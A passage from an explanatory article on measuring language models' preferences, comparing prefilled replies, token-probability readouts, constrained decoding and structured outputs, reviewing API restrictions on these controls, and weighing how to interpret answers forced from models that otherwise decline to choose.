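Cappelletti and colleagues also compared the prefill with a plain instruction to answer only with one of the options. Averaged over their 14 benchmarks, the instruction alone raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by about 23 points, most of the prefill's gain, but lowered Mistral-Nemo's by about 4. Results varied similarly between models in the Political Compass experiment. The prefill was more dependable, though for some models an instruction would have done nearly as well.

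The results are less reassuring on Moral Stories, which tests moral decisions and is the benchmark closest to a preference question. Gemma-7B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3% with the prefill. The researchers also repeated all the tests with ten differently worded prefills, from "I choose:" to long sentences about careful reflection. The wording hardly mattered on MMLU, where the standard deviation across the ten was below one point for every model. On Moral Stories, it ranged from 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 to 9.0 for Mistral-Nemo. Some other benchmarks were also sensitive to the wording, so the moral content is not necessarily the cause. If the choice among ten neutral phrases can change a model's accuracy this much on questions with an answer key, a preference measured with only one of them could easily depend on the phrase.

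These gains don't carry over to preferences, mainly because preferences have no answer key. On MMLU, the researchers know that the prefill improved the measurement because the answers matched the key more often. If a prefill raised the share of usable replies to a question about tea and coffee from 10% to 99%, the researcher still wouldn't know whether the additional choices reflected anything about the model. Cappelletti and colleagues also report that the models' confidence corresponded better to their accuracy, but accuracy can only be measured on questions that have correct answers.

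The non-answers also differ. A model that starts with "The correct answer is" is about to answer, so the prefill only skips the preamble. But if the model would have started with "As an AI, I don't have preferences", it might never have named a drink, and the prefill may be replacing a reply that contained no choice.

Without an answer key, a researcher can partly check prefilled answers by comparing them with the model's complete replies. Cappelletti and colleagues let the models answer freely and had other models work out which option each reply supported. The prefilled answers were mostly about as accurate as the free replies. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, however, the free replies did noticeably better on MathQA and on the harder set of science questions in ARC, probably because those questions need working out and the prefill makes the model answer at once. Similar accuracy does not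 mean that the two methods gave the same answer to each question. For preferences, a researcher could compare the answers question by question wherever the model answers without being forced. The questions that draw only disclaimers, for which the researcher needed the prefill, would remain unchecked.

### Who can still prefill a reply

Anthropic used to advertise prefilling as a special feature of Claude, but later restricted it and then withdrew it. By October 2025, Anthropic was telling developers that prefills did not work with extended thinking, the setting in which Claude reasons before replying. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for February 5, 2026 announced Claude Opus 4.6 and stated that the model does not support prefilled assistant messages.

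Anthropic has since made the restriction general. Its *Prompting best practices* explains that, starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, a request that ends with a partly written reply returns an error. Anthropic says the models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most tasks that used prefills no longer need them. In place of prefills, it recommends structured outputs, a form of constrained decoding, for getting a fixed format or a label, and clear prompting for avoiding unnecessary refusals.

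The same restriction can apply when another company provides access to Claude. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a complaint on a Google developer forum, a user of Google's Antigravity posted an error log from June 2026 that contains the message "The conversation must end with a user message."

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Sonnet 4.5 as retired on November 30, 2026, which leaves Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as the only models from before the change on the platforms that Anthropic operates. Opus 4.5 is due to retire on January 22, 2027. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages set their own retirement dates. Haiku 5.5 won't replace Haiku 4.5 for prefilling, since the October 7, 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warns that prefills can return an error on the newer model.

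Developers can still invent earlier turns, because Anthropic's ban covers only the last assistant message. A separate rule restricts editing a conversation once Claude has reasoned in it. Developers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks and send them back with the next request so that Claude can keep using it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that rejects the request if the system prompt, tools or messages before such a block have changed since it was produced. The check began with Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and also covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. For these four models, the error is the default only on accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, it applies to every account.

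Anthropic gives a different reason for this rule, which is to prevent distillation, the unauthorised use of one model's output to train another. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a block.

The rule prevents one kind of preference experiment. Suppose Claude reasons about tea and coffee and picks tea, and the researcher wants to change the original question but keep the reasoning, to see whether Claude still defends tea. That request would now fail. The researcher can have the encrypted reasoning blocks removed, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning, so the experiment no longer tests what the researcher intended. The check should not affect a conversation that the researcher has written from scratch, because it contains no encrypted blocks. Researchers also cannot turn off reasoning on every model, since Anthropic's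 *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that developers cannot do so for that model.

Other companies set their own rules on prefilling for the models they serve over the internet, so researchers have to check the rules for each model and release. These rules don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Whoever runs one controls all the text it receives and can put any words after the marker that opens the assistant turn, as Cappelletti and colleagues did with all eight of their models. Outside researchers can therefore freely use prefilled replies to study preferences in open-weight models, but for the newest Claude models they have to rely on insistent prompts, invented earlier turns or restricted outputs.

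## Restricting the output to the listed options

Insistent prompts and prefills make a choice likely, but the model can still write something else. Restricting the output prevents this. Researchers either look only at the probabilities of the listed options or use software to block all other tokens while the model generates its reply. Both methods return an option for nearly every question, including those the model would otherwise have answered with a disclaimer.

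### Reading the first token

For a first-token readout, the researcher lists the options under labels, say A for tea and B for coffee, runs the model once on the question, and takes the label with the higher first-token probability as the answer.

Several tokens can spell the same label, for example with or without a leading space. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. For each label, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that match it, ignoring spaces and capitalization. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, seven tokens match A and eight match B. This rule also counts the English article "a" toward A. That hardly matters straight after "I choose Option", where they measured the probabilities, but it could matter at the start of a reply.

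Two numbers describe the result. If M is the set of listed options and p(b) is the probability that the unconstrained model gives to option b, then the menu mass is

C = Σ p(b), summed over all b in M,

and the forced share of option a is

q(a) = p(a) / C.

Renormalisation divides the probability of each listed option by C, their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities no longer show how large C was, as a comparison of two invented models illustrates.

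| | p(A) | p(B) | All other tokens | Menu mass | Forced share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 67% |
| Model Y | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 67% |

Suppose all the other openings lead to disclaimers. Model X would then name a drink in about three replies out of a hundred and Model Y in ninety, yet both have a forced share of 67% for tea. If a researcher publishes only the forced share, readers can't tell a model that almost always gives a disclaimer from one that readily chooses a drink.

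The forced share can't reveal the difference because of how models compute probabilities. A model gives each token i a score uᵢ, called a logit, and converts the scores with the formula

p(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The sum in the denominator is the same for both labels, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

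log(p(A) / p(B)) = (u_A − u_B) / τ.

The ratio depends on the two labels' logits and the temperature, and the probability of a disclaimer has no effect on it.

Temperature does change the forced share. At a temperature of 1, both models favour tea by 2 to 1, a share of 67%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 4 to 1, which raises the share to 80%, while doubling it to 2 lowers the share to 59%. If the software always takes the most probable label, it chooses tea every time. The same model can therefore produce a share of 67% or 100%, so a reported share means little without the temperature.

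A low menu mass does not prove that the model would have declined, because it may have been about to choose a drink after first writing "Sure", "The" or an asterisk to put its answer in bold. To find out, the researcher can check which tokens hold the rest of the probability, or let the model write some complete replies.

### Blocking one token at a time

In constrained decoding, also called masking, the model does generate text, but before each token the software blocks any token that could no longer lead to a permitted reply. It then renormalises the remaining probabilities, draws a token and repeats. If the permitted replies are single-token labels, the model outputs A with probability q(A), so masking and the readout agree.

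They can differ when an answer takes more than one token. Suppose the permitted replies are "Tea." and "Coffee.", with the full stop as a separate token. The model gives "Tea" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, but a full stop would follow only 1% of the time, because the model would usually write "Tea and coffee both have their merits". "Coffee" has a probability of 0.1, and a full stop would follow 90% of the time.

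| Reply | First word | Full stop after it | Whole reply | Share with masking | Share among whole replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tea." | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 83% | 5% |
| "Coffee." | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 17% | 95% |

With masking, "Tea" gets 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, of the probability at the first step. At the second step, the full stop is the only permitted token, so the software gives it a probability of 1 after either word. The final probabilities therefore don't reflect that the model would hardly ever stop after "Tea" without masking.

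The alternative is to condition on the whole answer, which means asking how often the model picks tea among the replies that consist of exactly one permitted answer. "Tea." has a probability of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and "Coffee." one of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so tea gets 0.005 / 0.095, or about 5%. In general, for a permitted reply y made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

masking: P(y) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / Zₜ

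whole answer: P(y) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / Σ_z p(z | x),

where Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, and z runs over all the permitted replies. The second denominator is the same for every option. The first depends on the path, so masking favours an option most when the model was least likely to finish it. In the example, it took the opening of a both-sides answer and turned it into a choice of tea.

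A researcher can condition on the listed options without special software by letting the model write freely and discarding every reply that isn't exactly "Tea." or "Coffee.". At a combined probability of 0.095, about one reply in ten or eleven is usable. With access to the probabilities, the researcher can calculate each option's share directly.

However, the 5% is not necessarily the better estimate of a preference. Conditioning on the exact words "Tea." also discards replies that choose tea and give a reason, such as "Tea, because it is gentler in the evening". If a model tends to explain its choice when it picks tea but not when it picks coffee, counting only one-word replies will understate how often it chooses tea. The example only shows that two ways of enforcing the same list can produce opposite majorities from the same model.

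Labelling the options with letters avoids most of this because the whole choice fits into one token, although an "A" may be the first word of a sentence rather than a label.

### Scoring whole options

When the options are phrases, a researcher can compute the probability of each one in full, as if the model had written it, and take the highest. The score is usually a sum of logarithms:

S(a) = Σₜ log p(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁).

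This avoids the problem with masking, since the score includes every token of the option and, if the researcher adds a full stop, the end of the answer too. But it tends to favour short options, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

A common correction is to divide the score by the number of tokens, but this can overcorrect and favor longer options. Suppose the options are water and orange juice. The model gives "water" a probability of 0.10. It gives "orange" 0.08 and then "juice" 0.95. Water has the higher total probability, 0.10 to 0.076. Orange juice has the higher average log probability per token, −1.29 to −2.30, because "juice" is easy to predict after "orange", which has nothing to do with the model's preference.

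Familiar phrases also score higher than unusual ones with the same meaning. Researchers can try to correct for this by subtracting the score that the same words get after a prompt that asks for no choice, but the result then depends on the comparison prompt. Rewording the options and checking that the same one still scores highest is safer.

### How often the readout matches the written answer

A readout selects an option label without the model writing a reply. If the model does write a reply to the same prompt, it may name a different option or none. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in chat models from 2023. Those rates are out of date, but researchers still use readouts of this kind.

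They took 414 questions about public issues from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and put them to six models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. "Refused" was among the listed options. Each question appeared ten times with the options in different orders. There were four prompts:

1. The low-constraint prompt asked the model to select one of the listed options.
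2. The medium prompt also told it to give only a single letter.
3. The high prompt told it to start its answer with a single letter.
4. The example prompt repeated the low-constraint instruction and added a sample question with the answer "C".

The researchers trained another model to identify which option a written reply supported, using replies they had labelled by hand. It classified 99% of the test replies correctly.

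Among the Llama 2 models, the mismatch between readout and written answer fell with size, from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. The Mistral models generally had less mismatch than the Llama 2 models. Going from the low to the high constraint reduced the mismatch in every model except the newer Mistral 7B, but did not eliminate it.

Refusals were an important cause of the mismatch. Wang and colleagues counted both choosing "Refused" and declining in writing to answer, and found that the smallest Llama 2 refused up to 51.4% of the time and the largest less than 10%. When a model refused, the readout could still show an opinion on immigration or gun control that was absent from the model's reply. But a considerable part of the mismatch had other causes. Even if every written refusal by the smallest model had produced a mismatch, that could not account for all of the 66.2%.

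With the example prompt, which included the sample answer "C", the readout for the largest Llama 2 was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the high constraint. The researchers had shuffled the options, so C stood for different opinions in different runs and the model can't have been favouring the content. Its written answers were spread more evenly over the letters. When the researchers changed the sample answer to "A/B/C", both the readout and the written answers shifted towards A and B. Sample answers are a common way to teach a model the format of a quiz, but in a preference question they can influence the answer.

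The written answers were also more consistent than the readouts across the ten orders, in every model except Mixtral. The researchers measured consistency by entropy,

H = −Σ P(a) log P(a),

where P(a) is the share of the ten runs in which the model gave answer a. It is zero if the answer is always the same. Under the low constraint, the smallest Llama 2 had an entropy of 1.19 for the readout and 0.41 for the written answers. This comparison probably flatters the written answers, since a model that refuses a question in all ten orders scores a perfect zero. In a model that refuses so often, part of the consistency may simply be consistent refusal.

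Exam questions are a cleaner test because they have an answer key. On the knowledge test MMLU, the smallest Llama 2 model got 41.0% right in its written answers and 34.9% by the readout. The largest model's scores were closer, at 55.6% and 53.9%. Even on this test, the smallest model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, although the readout still assigned it an answer to each.

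*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with four models on MMLU, and also altered the questions, for example by adding typing errors or swapping words. The readout and the written answer disagreed on 10.2% of questions for Mistral 7B and 56.8% for Gemma 7B. The table shows the entropy of the answers when only the order of the options changed.

| Model | Mismatch | Entropy, readout | Entropy, written answer |
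|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The written answers were steadier where the two methods often disagreed. The researchers also corrected the readout with PriDe, which estimates a model's bias towards each label and removes it from the probabilities. In the two models where the methods disagreed more than 50% of the time, the uncorrected written answers still showed less of this bias than the corrected readout.

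Part of the trouble was that the readout looked in the wrong place. Llama 2 always started with a space, and Gemma usually repeated the word "Answer:" before the letter. *Look at the Text* therefore also read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the readouts slightly more robust, but the written answers still did better. (A prefill such as "my answer is:" is another way to get the label into the expected position.)

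These results favour written answers when a model gives one. They are less helpful for the questions on which researchers use a readout, because models often respond to those with a disclaimer. In such cases, the mismatch shows that the readout produced an opinion the model would not have expressed, but it does not show whether the model already leaned that way. The results also do not settle how well scoring whole options works. Wang and colleagues tested only the first token and called for similar comparisons of other probability-based methods.

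### Menu mass in newer models

Menu mass is easy to compute from the same run as the readout. Buchanan and Foster call it the "completeness index" and report it for seven open-weight models and five that companies serve over the internet. In June 2026, they asked each model to choose between two portfolios, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. They told each model to reply with A or B only, and ended the prompt with the words "I choose Option".

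For the open-weight models, the index is the probability of the labels A and B, averaged over 7,786 prompts. The companies' models didn't all reveal their probabilities, so for those the index is the share of sampled replies that the researchers' software could read as a valid label. The last column comes from questions in which A and B were the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster calculate it as

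R = 1 − |p(A) − p(B)| / (p(A) + p(B)),

which is 1 if the model splits evenly between the two labels and 0 if it always picks the same one.

| Model | Completeness index | R for identical options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 |
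| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.072 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.964 | 0.000 |

Most models put nearly all their probability on the two labels, so renormalising changed almost nothing. Llama 3.1 70B was the exception, with about a quarter of its probability elsewhere. Its menu mass, the share of probability on the labels, was 0.763 when the prompt set out the portfolios as a compact table and 0.670 with a differently worded instruction, so menu mass depends on both the model and the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter version of the same model had a higher menu mass, so larger models did not always comply better.

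These values come from prompts that already pushed the models strongly to choose, so they don't show how often a model would choose if nobody insisted. The open-weight models received an insistent instruction, and their replies were prefilled with "I choose Option". For the companies' models, the same words came at the end of the user's message, where they are only part of the question, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. The subject may also matter, since a choice between two portfolios is less likely to lead to a disclaimer than a question about abortion.

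The name "completeness" comes from economics, where preferences are complete if the chooser can rank any two options, with ties allowed. Buchanan and Foster reason that a reply outside the menu conveys no ranking, so the index should measure how close a model comes to this ideal. But a reply inside the menu need not convey a ranking either. Gemma 4 has an index of 1.000, yet it also put practically all its probability on one label when the two portfolios were identical, so its output looked like a firm choice even though there was nothing to rank. As the paper points out, the index would also be exactly 1 for any model if the software masked every token except the option labels. The index measures how well the output keeps to the list, which is useful, but it can't distinguish a model that has a ranking from one that always names a letter.

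(The researchers corrected for position bias before they tested the other choices. In those, models did follow the content. All twelve favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts.)

Training can raise menu mass directly. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have one of two chosen attitudes to risk, and included a penalty for putting probability on anything except the labels:

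penalty = −log(p(A) + p(B)).

The index rose from 0.902 to 0.996 for the nearly risk-neutral version and 0.991 for the more cautious one. The two versions had almost the same menu mass despite their different preferences. A developer's ordinary training could similarly raise the index without giving a model any new preference, if it rewards the model for keeping to a requested format.

### Eight methods on the same surveys

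The choice of method can matter as much as the model. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways to get a listed answer, using 32 million simulated responses from ten open-weight models or settings in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. Each prompt described a real respondent to a political survey in the United States or Germany by features such as age, state and party. The model had to predict that person's answer, and the study compared the prediction with the real answer.

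They also listed the options in full or with letters, and in the original or reverse order. The table shows how well each method's answers agreed across these four versions, measured by Fleiss's kappa. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. JSON is a standard text format for data.

| Method | How it gets the answer | 7–8B models | 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
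| First-token probabilities | Compares the options' first tokens | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First-token restricted | The same, with all other tokens blocked | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Compares the options after "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | Model writes one option into a JSON form | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | Model writes reasoning, then one option, in JSON | 0.48 | 0.69 |
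| Verbalized distribution | Model writes a probability for every option | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Open-ended classification | Model writes freely, then classifies its own text | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Open-ended distribution | Model writes freely, then turns its text into probabilities | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The methods based on token probabilities gave the least consistent results. With the larger models, a restricted choice in JSON was nearly as stable as free text, even though it left no room for an explanation. The smallest models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, did badly with every method, scoring no higher than 0.34.

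Blocking tokens can't change which of the remaining options is the most probable, so the difference between the first two rows probably comes from how the probabilities are collected. Many services return only the most probable tokens, so an option further down the list gets no value unless the software blocks the tokens above it. The researchers also left out results with more than 10% invalid answers, which may have removed different runs for different methods.

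It is less clear why JSON works so much better than a readout. The opening of the JSON form comes before the answer, much as a prefill would, but the prefix "My answer is" did not bring a similar gain. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that filling in a form resembles the tasks developers train chat models on, while single-token probabilities are poorly suited to models trained this way.

The restricted choice was also usually more accurate than the plain readout. The researchers scored each method's predictions from 0 to 1 by macro F1, which gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. After adjusting for differences between models and answer formats, the restricted choice scored 0.148 higher than the plain readout on the 2016 American election survey and 0.242 and 0.218 higher on two German ones. On an American survey about social change, the gain was only 0.015, which was not statistically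 significant. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The verbalized distribution best matched the spread of answers in whole groups of people.

The researchers advise against methods based on token probabilities and recommend trying restricted generation first, but their advice is about simulating people. The system prompt described the model as a political scientist predicting responses, so a disclaimer about having no opinions would have been out of place. The agreement scores are more relevant to a model's own preferences than the accuracy scores are, because they don't require human answers for comparison. A preference that changes with the order of the options is doubtful in a person or a model, although stable answers could still come from a consistent bias in the method.

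The verbalized distribution lets a model state indifference within the required format, which a single label doesn't allow. For example, the model can write 50% for tea and 50% for coffee. But the percentages are text the model has written, and they may not match how often it would choose each drink.

### Which controls are still available

A researcher using an open-weight model can read every logit, block any token and set any temperature. Companies that serve models over the internet decide which of these controls to offer through their API, the interface other programs use to send requests.

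Token probabilities are the hardest to get. Buchanan and Foster obtained first-token probabilities from Google for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in June 2026 but report that Anthropic's API exposes none. Accounts of OpenAI's API conflict. Ahnert and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it returns the 20 most probable tokens, while Buchanan and Foster, who tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, say it offers no token probabilities. Access may depend on the model and the type of request, so researchers should test it before designing a study that needs it.

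An API that returns only the top 20 tokens may omit some of the listed options, leaving menu mass incomplete. If "B" is missing, the researcher knows only that it is no more probable than the twentieth token. For Model X above, that could leave the forced share undetermined.

Since late 2025, Anthropic has added one way to restrict the output and withdrawn others. The table is based on Anthropic's release notes up to September 2026.

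| Control | What it does | Position on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Structured outputs | Guarantees a reply in a set format | Beta from November 14, 2025; out of beta on Anthropic's own API on January 29, 2026, for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Sampling settings | Change the temperature or exclude improbable tokens | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 reject all values except the default |
| Forced tool choice | Requires the model to call a tool | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reject it, from September 1, 2026 |

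A tool is a function that the developer describes and the model can call. To force an answer, researchers can define a tool called "record choice", which accepts only "tea" or "coffee", and require the model to call it. On Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, developers can still offer Claude the tool but can no longer require Claude to use it. Anthropic recommends strict tool use or structured outputs instead. Strict tool use guarantees that any call has the right form, but Claude can still reply in words without making a call. Of the two, only structured outputs can force an answer, using a format that permits only the listed options.

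Structured outputs do not recreate a first-token readout on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because adaptive thinking is always on and Claude can reason before it answers. Some requests may also produce no choice. Anthropic runs separate safety classifiers on the requests and replies of models such as Fable 5, and the API reports a refusal when a classifier declines a request. That refusal comes from the classifier, so it is weak evidence of what Claude prefers.

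The loss of the temperature setting matters less. Researchers can't make the newer models more or less random, but they can repeat a question at the default setting and count the answers. The cost is precision. Buchanan and Foster sampled each portfolio question 20 times from the Claude and GPT models when they estimated attitudes to risk. With 20 draws and a true share of 67%, the standard error is

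√(0.67 × 0.33 / 20) ≈ 0.105,

or about ten percentage points, so a single question can't separate a clear lean from an even split. They could estimate risk attitudes because they pooled hundreds of questions.

Without the probabilities, menu mass is harder to estimate than the forced share. A readout gives both, but structured outputs return a listed option every time, so the replies don't show how much probability the software removed. The researcher has to ask the same question again without the restriction and count how often the model makes a choice. For a model like X, a hundred unrestricted replies would contain about three choices, enough to show that the model usually declines but far too few to check which drink it favours.

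## What a forced answer could show: the competing interpretations

Suppose a model answers a question about tea and coffee with a disclaimer 97 times out of 100, but usually names tea when a researcher forces it to choose. The forced answers have at least four possible explanations. The model may prefer tea, with the disclaimer hiding that preference. It may lean only very slightly towards tea. The method may have created the answer through the order of the options, the wording or the inserted text. Or the forcing may have made the model write as a different character who prefers tea. The explanation can differ between questions, since a model may have a firm preference about one pair of options and none about another.

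### A preference behind the disclaimer

Disclaimer training could teach a model what to say about its preferences without changing how it ranks the options. Similarly, a civil servant who may not comment on party politics can still have a favourite party, and her silence is no evidence about how she votes.

A formula of the kind psychologists use for perception makes this precise. Let v be how much more the model values tea than coffee, and let e be normally distributed noise that varies from reply to reply, with standard deviation σ. The model volunteers a choice only if v + e is further from zero than some threshold c, and otherwise gives a disclaimer. Under force the threshold no longer matters, and the model names tea whenever v + e is above zero:

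P(tea | forced) = Φ(v/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With v = 2σ and c = 4σ, the model volunteers a choice in about 2% of its replies and names tea in 98% of its forced answers. Training that raises c makes disclaimers more common but has no effect on the forced answers.

This is the best argument for forcing, but it only shows that a preference could survive disclaimer training. The formula assumes that v exists, and a forced answer can't confirm this, because a model with no ranking also has to name something. Training could also change v itself, since rewarding even-handed replies may make the model value the options more equally.

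### A very weak lean

The same formula describes a model that barely distinguishes between the two drinks. If v is 0.2σ and c is 2.3σ, the model again states a choice in about 2% of its unforced replies, but it names tea in only 58% of its forced answers. Two models can therefore give disclaimers equally often even when one has a much stronger preference than the other.

A researcher needs about 160 independent answers to tell 58% from an even split by two standard errors. A lean this small can still matter, because if a million users insisted on an answer, the model would recommend tea to 580,000 of them.

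A single forced answer looks the same whether the lean is strong or slight. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) criticises forced choices between two options for merging preference strength, indifference and uncertainty into one outcome. When the models it tested could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" about pairs of abstract values, their remaining choices gave a ranking that better matched their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. The formula suggests why. In the example with the weak lean, the few choices the model makes when it is free not to choose favour tea by about three to one. Each of these choices still depends on noise, which must exceed 2.1σ in one direction to produce tea and 2.5σ in the other to produce coffee, and the second happens about a third as often.

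### An answer created by the method

If nothing about tea or coffee leads the model to favour one of them, something else will decide the forced answer, such as the position of the option, the letter beside it or how often the word follows "I would choose" in ordinary writing. These influences can be strong and completely consistent, as Gemma 4's choices between identical portfolios showed, so a model may give the same answer every time a researcher repeats the prompt without preferring either drink.

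Swapping the options reveals an effect of position, but word association is harder to test for. A model might name tea whichever option comes first, under every instruction and after every neutral prefill, simply because "tea" is a likely word in all these contexts. If the model also steers users towards tea when nobody asks it to choose, the association counts as a disposition in the sense used here, whatever its origin. Anyone who calls the answer an artifact of forcing has to show that the tendency disappears when the model isn't forced to choose.

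Zaller and Feldman (1992) give a reason not to set the standard higher than this. They argue that most people answer survey questions from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads at that moment. If a preference had to exist as a finished opinion before anyone asked about it, many human opinions wouldn't count either.

### A different character

Post-training makes the assistant by far the most likely character to speak in the assistant turn, but the model can still write as other characters. The assistant rarely begins a reply with "I would choose", so a prefill with these words is evidence that another character is speaking.

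Suppose that, before the reply begins, the model gives a 95% probability to the assistant as the speaker and 5% to an ordinary person. The assistant opens with "I would choose" 1% of the time and the person 40% of the time. Once a researcher has inserted these words, Bayes' rule gives

P(person | prefill) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.68.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that models track speakers this neatly, but the example illustrates how a few neutral words could change who is speaking. The continuation may contain signs of the change. For example, a model that picks tea "because it is gentler in the evening" is writing as someone who has evenings and drinks tea. In the survey by Kour and colleagues, Llama 3.3 wrote that it was answering from a human standpoint, and it reversed its answer when it reconsidered as a digital assistant.

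Röttger and colleagues discuss the view, taken from Shanahan and colleagues, that a model without post-training has no single persona and can express many characters, so it makes no sense to assign it fixed opinions. They add that post-training gives a chat model default positions, which researchers can meaningfully study. They place the models they tested somewhere between a stable persona and an unlimited range of characters, because the models kept the same opinion across prompt wordings on some propositions but not on others.

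If forcing a model to answer evokes the same character every time, the character's answers can look just like a preference of the assistant. They will stay the same when the options are reordered, and probably under many changes of wording. The difference should appear in ordinary work, where the assistant is speaking instead of the character.

### Declining is also a behaviour

These four explanations concern the answer a model gives when forced. A theory of the model's preferences must also explain why it otherwise declines, since declining can be the more stable behaviour. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers to the Political Compass Test at any level of force, and Gemma 4 never took a position on abortion. A researcher who treats consistent choices of tea as evidence about a model should also treat consistent declining as evidence.

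A model can decline to choose between tea and coffee when declining is allowed, and pick tea when it isn't, without contradicting itself. Ranking declining first, tea second and coffee third explains both choices. Similarly, a waiter learns a customer's second choice when her usual soup runs out and she has to pick the salad or the pie.

The inference from soup to salad holds only if removing the soup doesn't change how the customer compares the other two dishes. An insistence prompt may violate the equivalent condition for models, because it adds text as well as ruling out a reply. Masking leaves the prompt unchanged, so it comes closer to just removing an option, although it can distort answers of more than one token. A ranking with D at the top is also only one possible explanation for declining. The model may instead be following a rule about sensitive subjects, or correctly reporting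 that it has no ranking.

People also answer "don't know" for different reasons. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of research on people who lack real opinions, describes a national survey on wind energy in which interviewers classed 45.2% of these answers as ambivalence and the rest as having no opinion. Smith adds that people may say "don't know" to protect their privacy, to be polite or to hide an unpopular view. The last reason resembles the hidden preference that a researcher hopes to find behind a model's disclaimer.

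### Whether force disqualifies an answer

Röttger and colleagues argue that when a model takes no side by default, the side it picks when a researcher forces it to choose does not justify conclusions about the model. They dispute the claim that forcing "unlocks" political values the model already had. They also point out that most such studies are meant to show how models may affect their users, who don't usually ask survey questions.

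The argument works well against claims about what users will encounter. If a model almost always declines to discuss abortion, its forced answer poorly describes its conversations on the subject. The argument is weaker against the claim that the model has some underlying tendency. A judge who would rather not decide a close case still has to rule for one party, and her ruling can reveal how she reads the law. Lawyers trust this inference because she also gives reasons and has ruled on other cases. Without that evidence, a single ruling, like a single forced answer, could reflect almost anything.

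A forced answer can therefore still be useful, but the researcher needs other evidence before drawing a conclusion from it. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting tested. The claim "This model picked tea after this prefill" holds under all four explanations, while "This model prefers tea" is true only if the model has a preference or a lean, and evidence for either has to come from outside the forced answer.

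### Forced guesses in blindsight

Blindsight is the human case that best supports forcing. Damage to the visual cortex can leave people blind in part of their visual field. Some of them insist they see nothing there, yet when an experimenter makes them guess where a light appeared or which way a line points, they are right far more often than chance. In the 1970s, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied this ability in a patient known as D.B., who believed he was only guessing.

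If a patient guesses between two alternatives 100 times, he will get 50 right on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A score of 80 is six standard deviations above that, so his brain must have picked up something about the stimulus, even if he says he didn't see it. Similarly, a model that says it has no preference may still have one.

The analogy fails because blindsight is convincing only when the guesses can be checked. The experimenter knows where the light was and can count the correct guesses. If a model names tea 80 times out of 100, the researcher knows that something makes tea the more likely answer, but has no correct answer to show whether it was the model's preference or the word order. The denials also differ, because a patient has every reason to report what he sees, which makes his denial surprising, whereas developers may have trained the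 model to give its disclaimer regardless of what it prefers.

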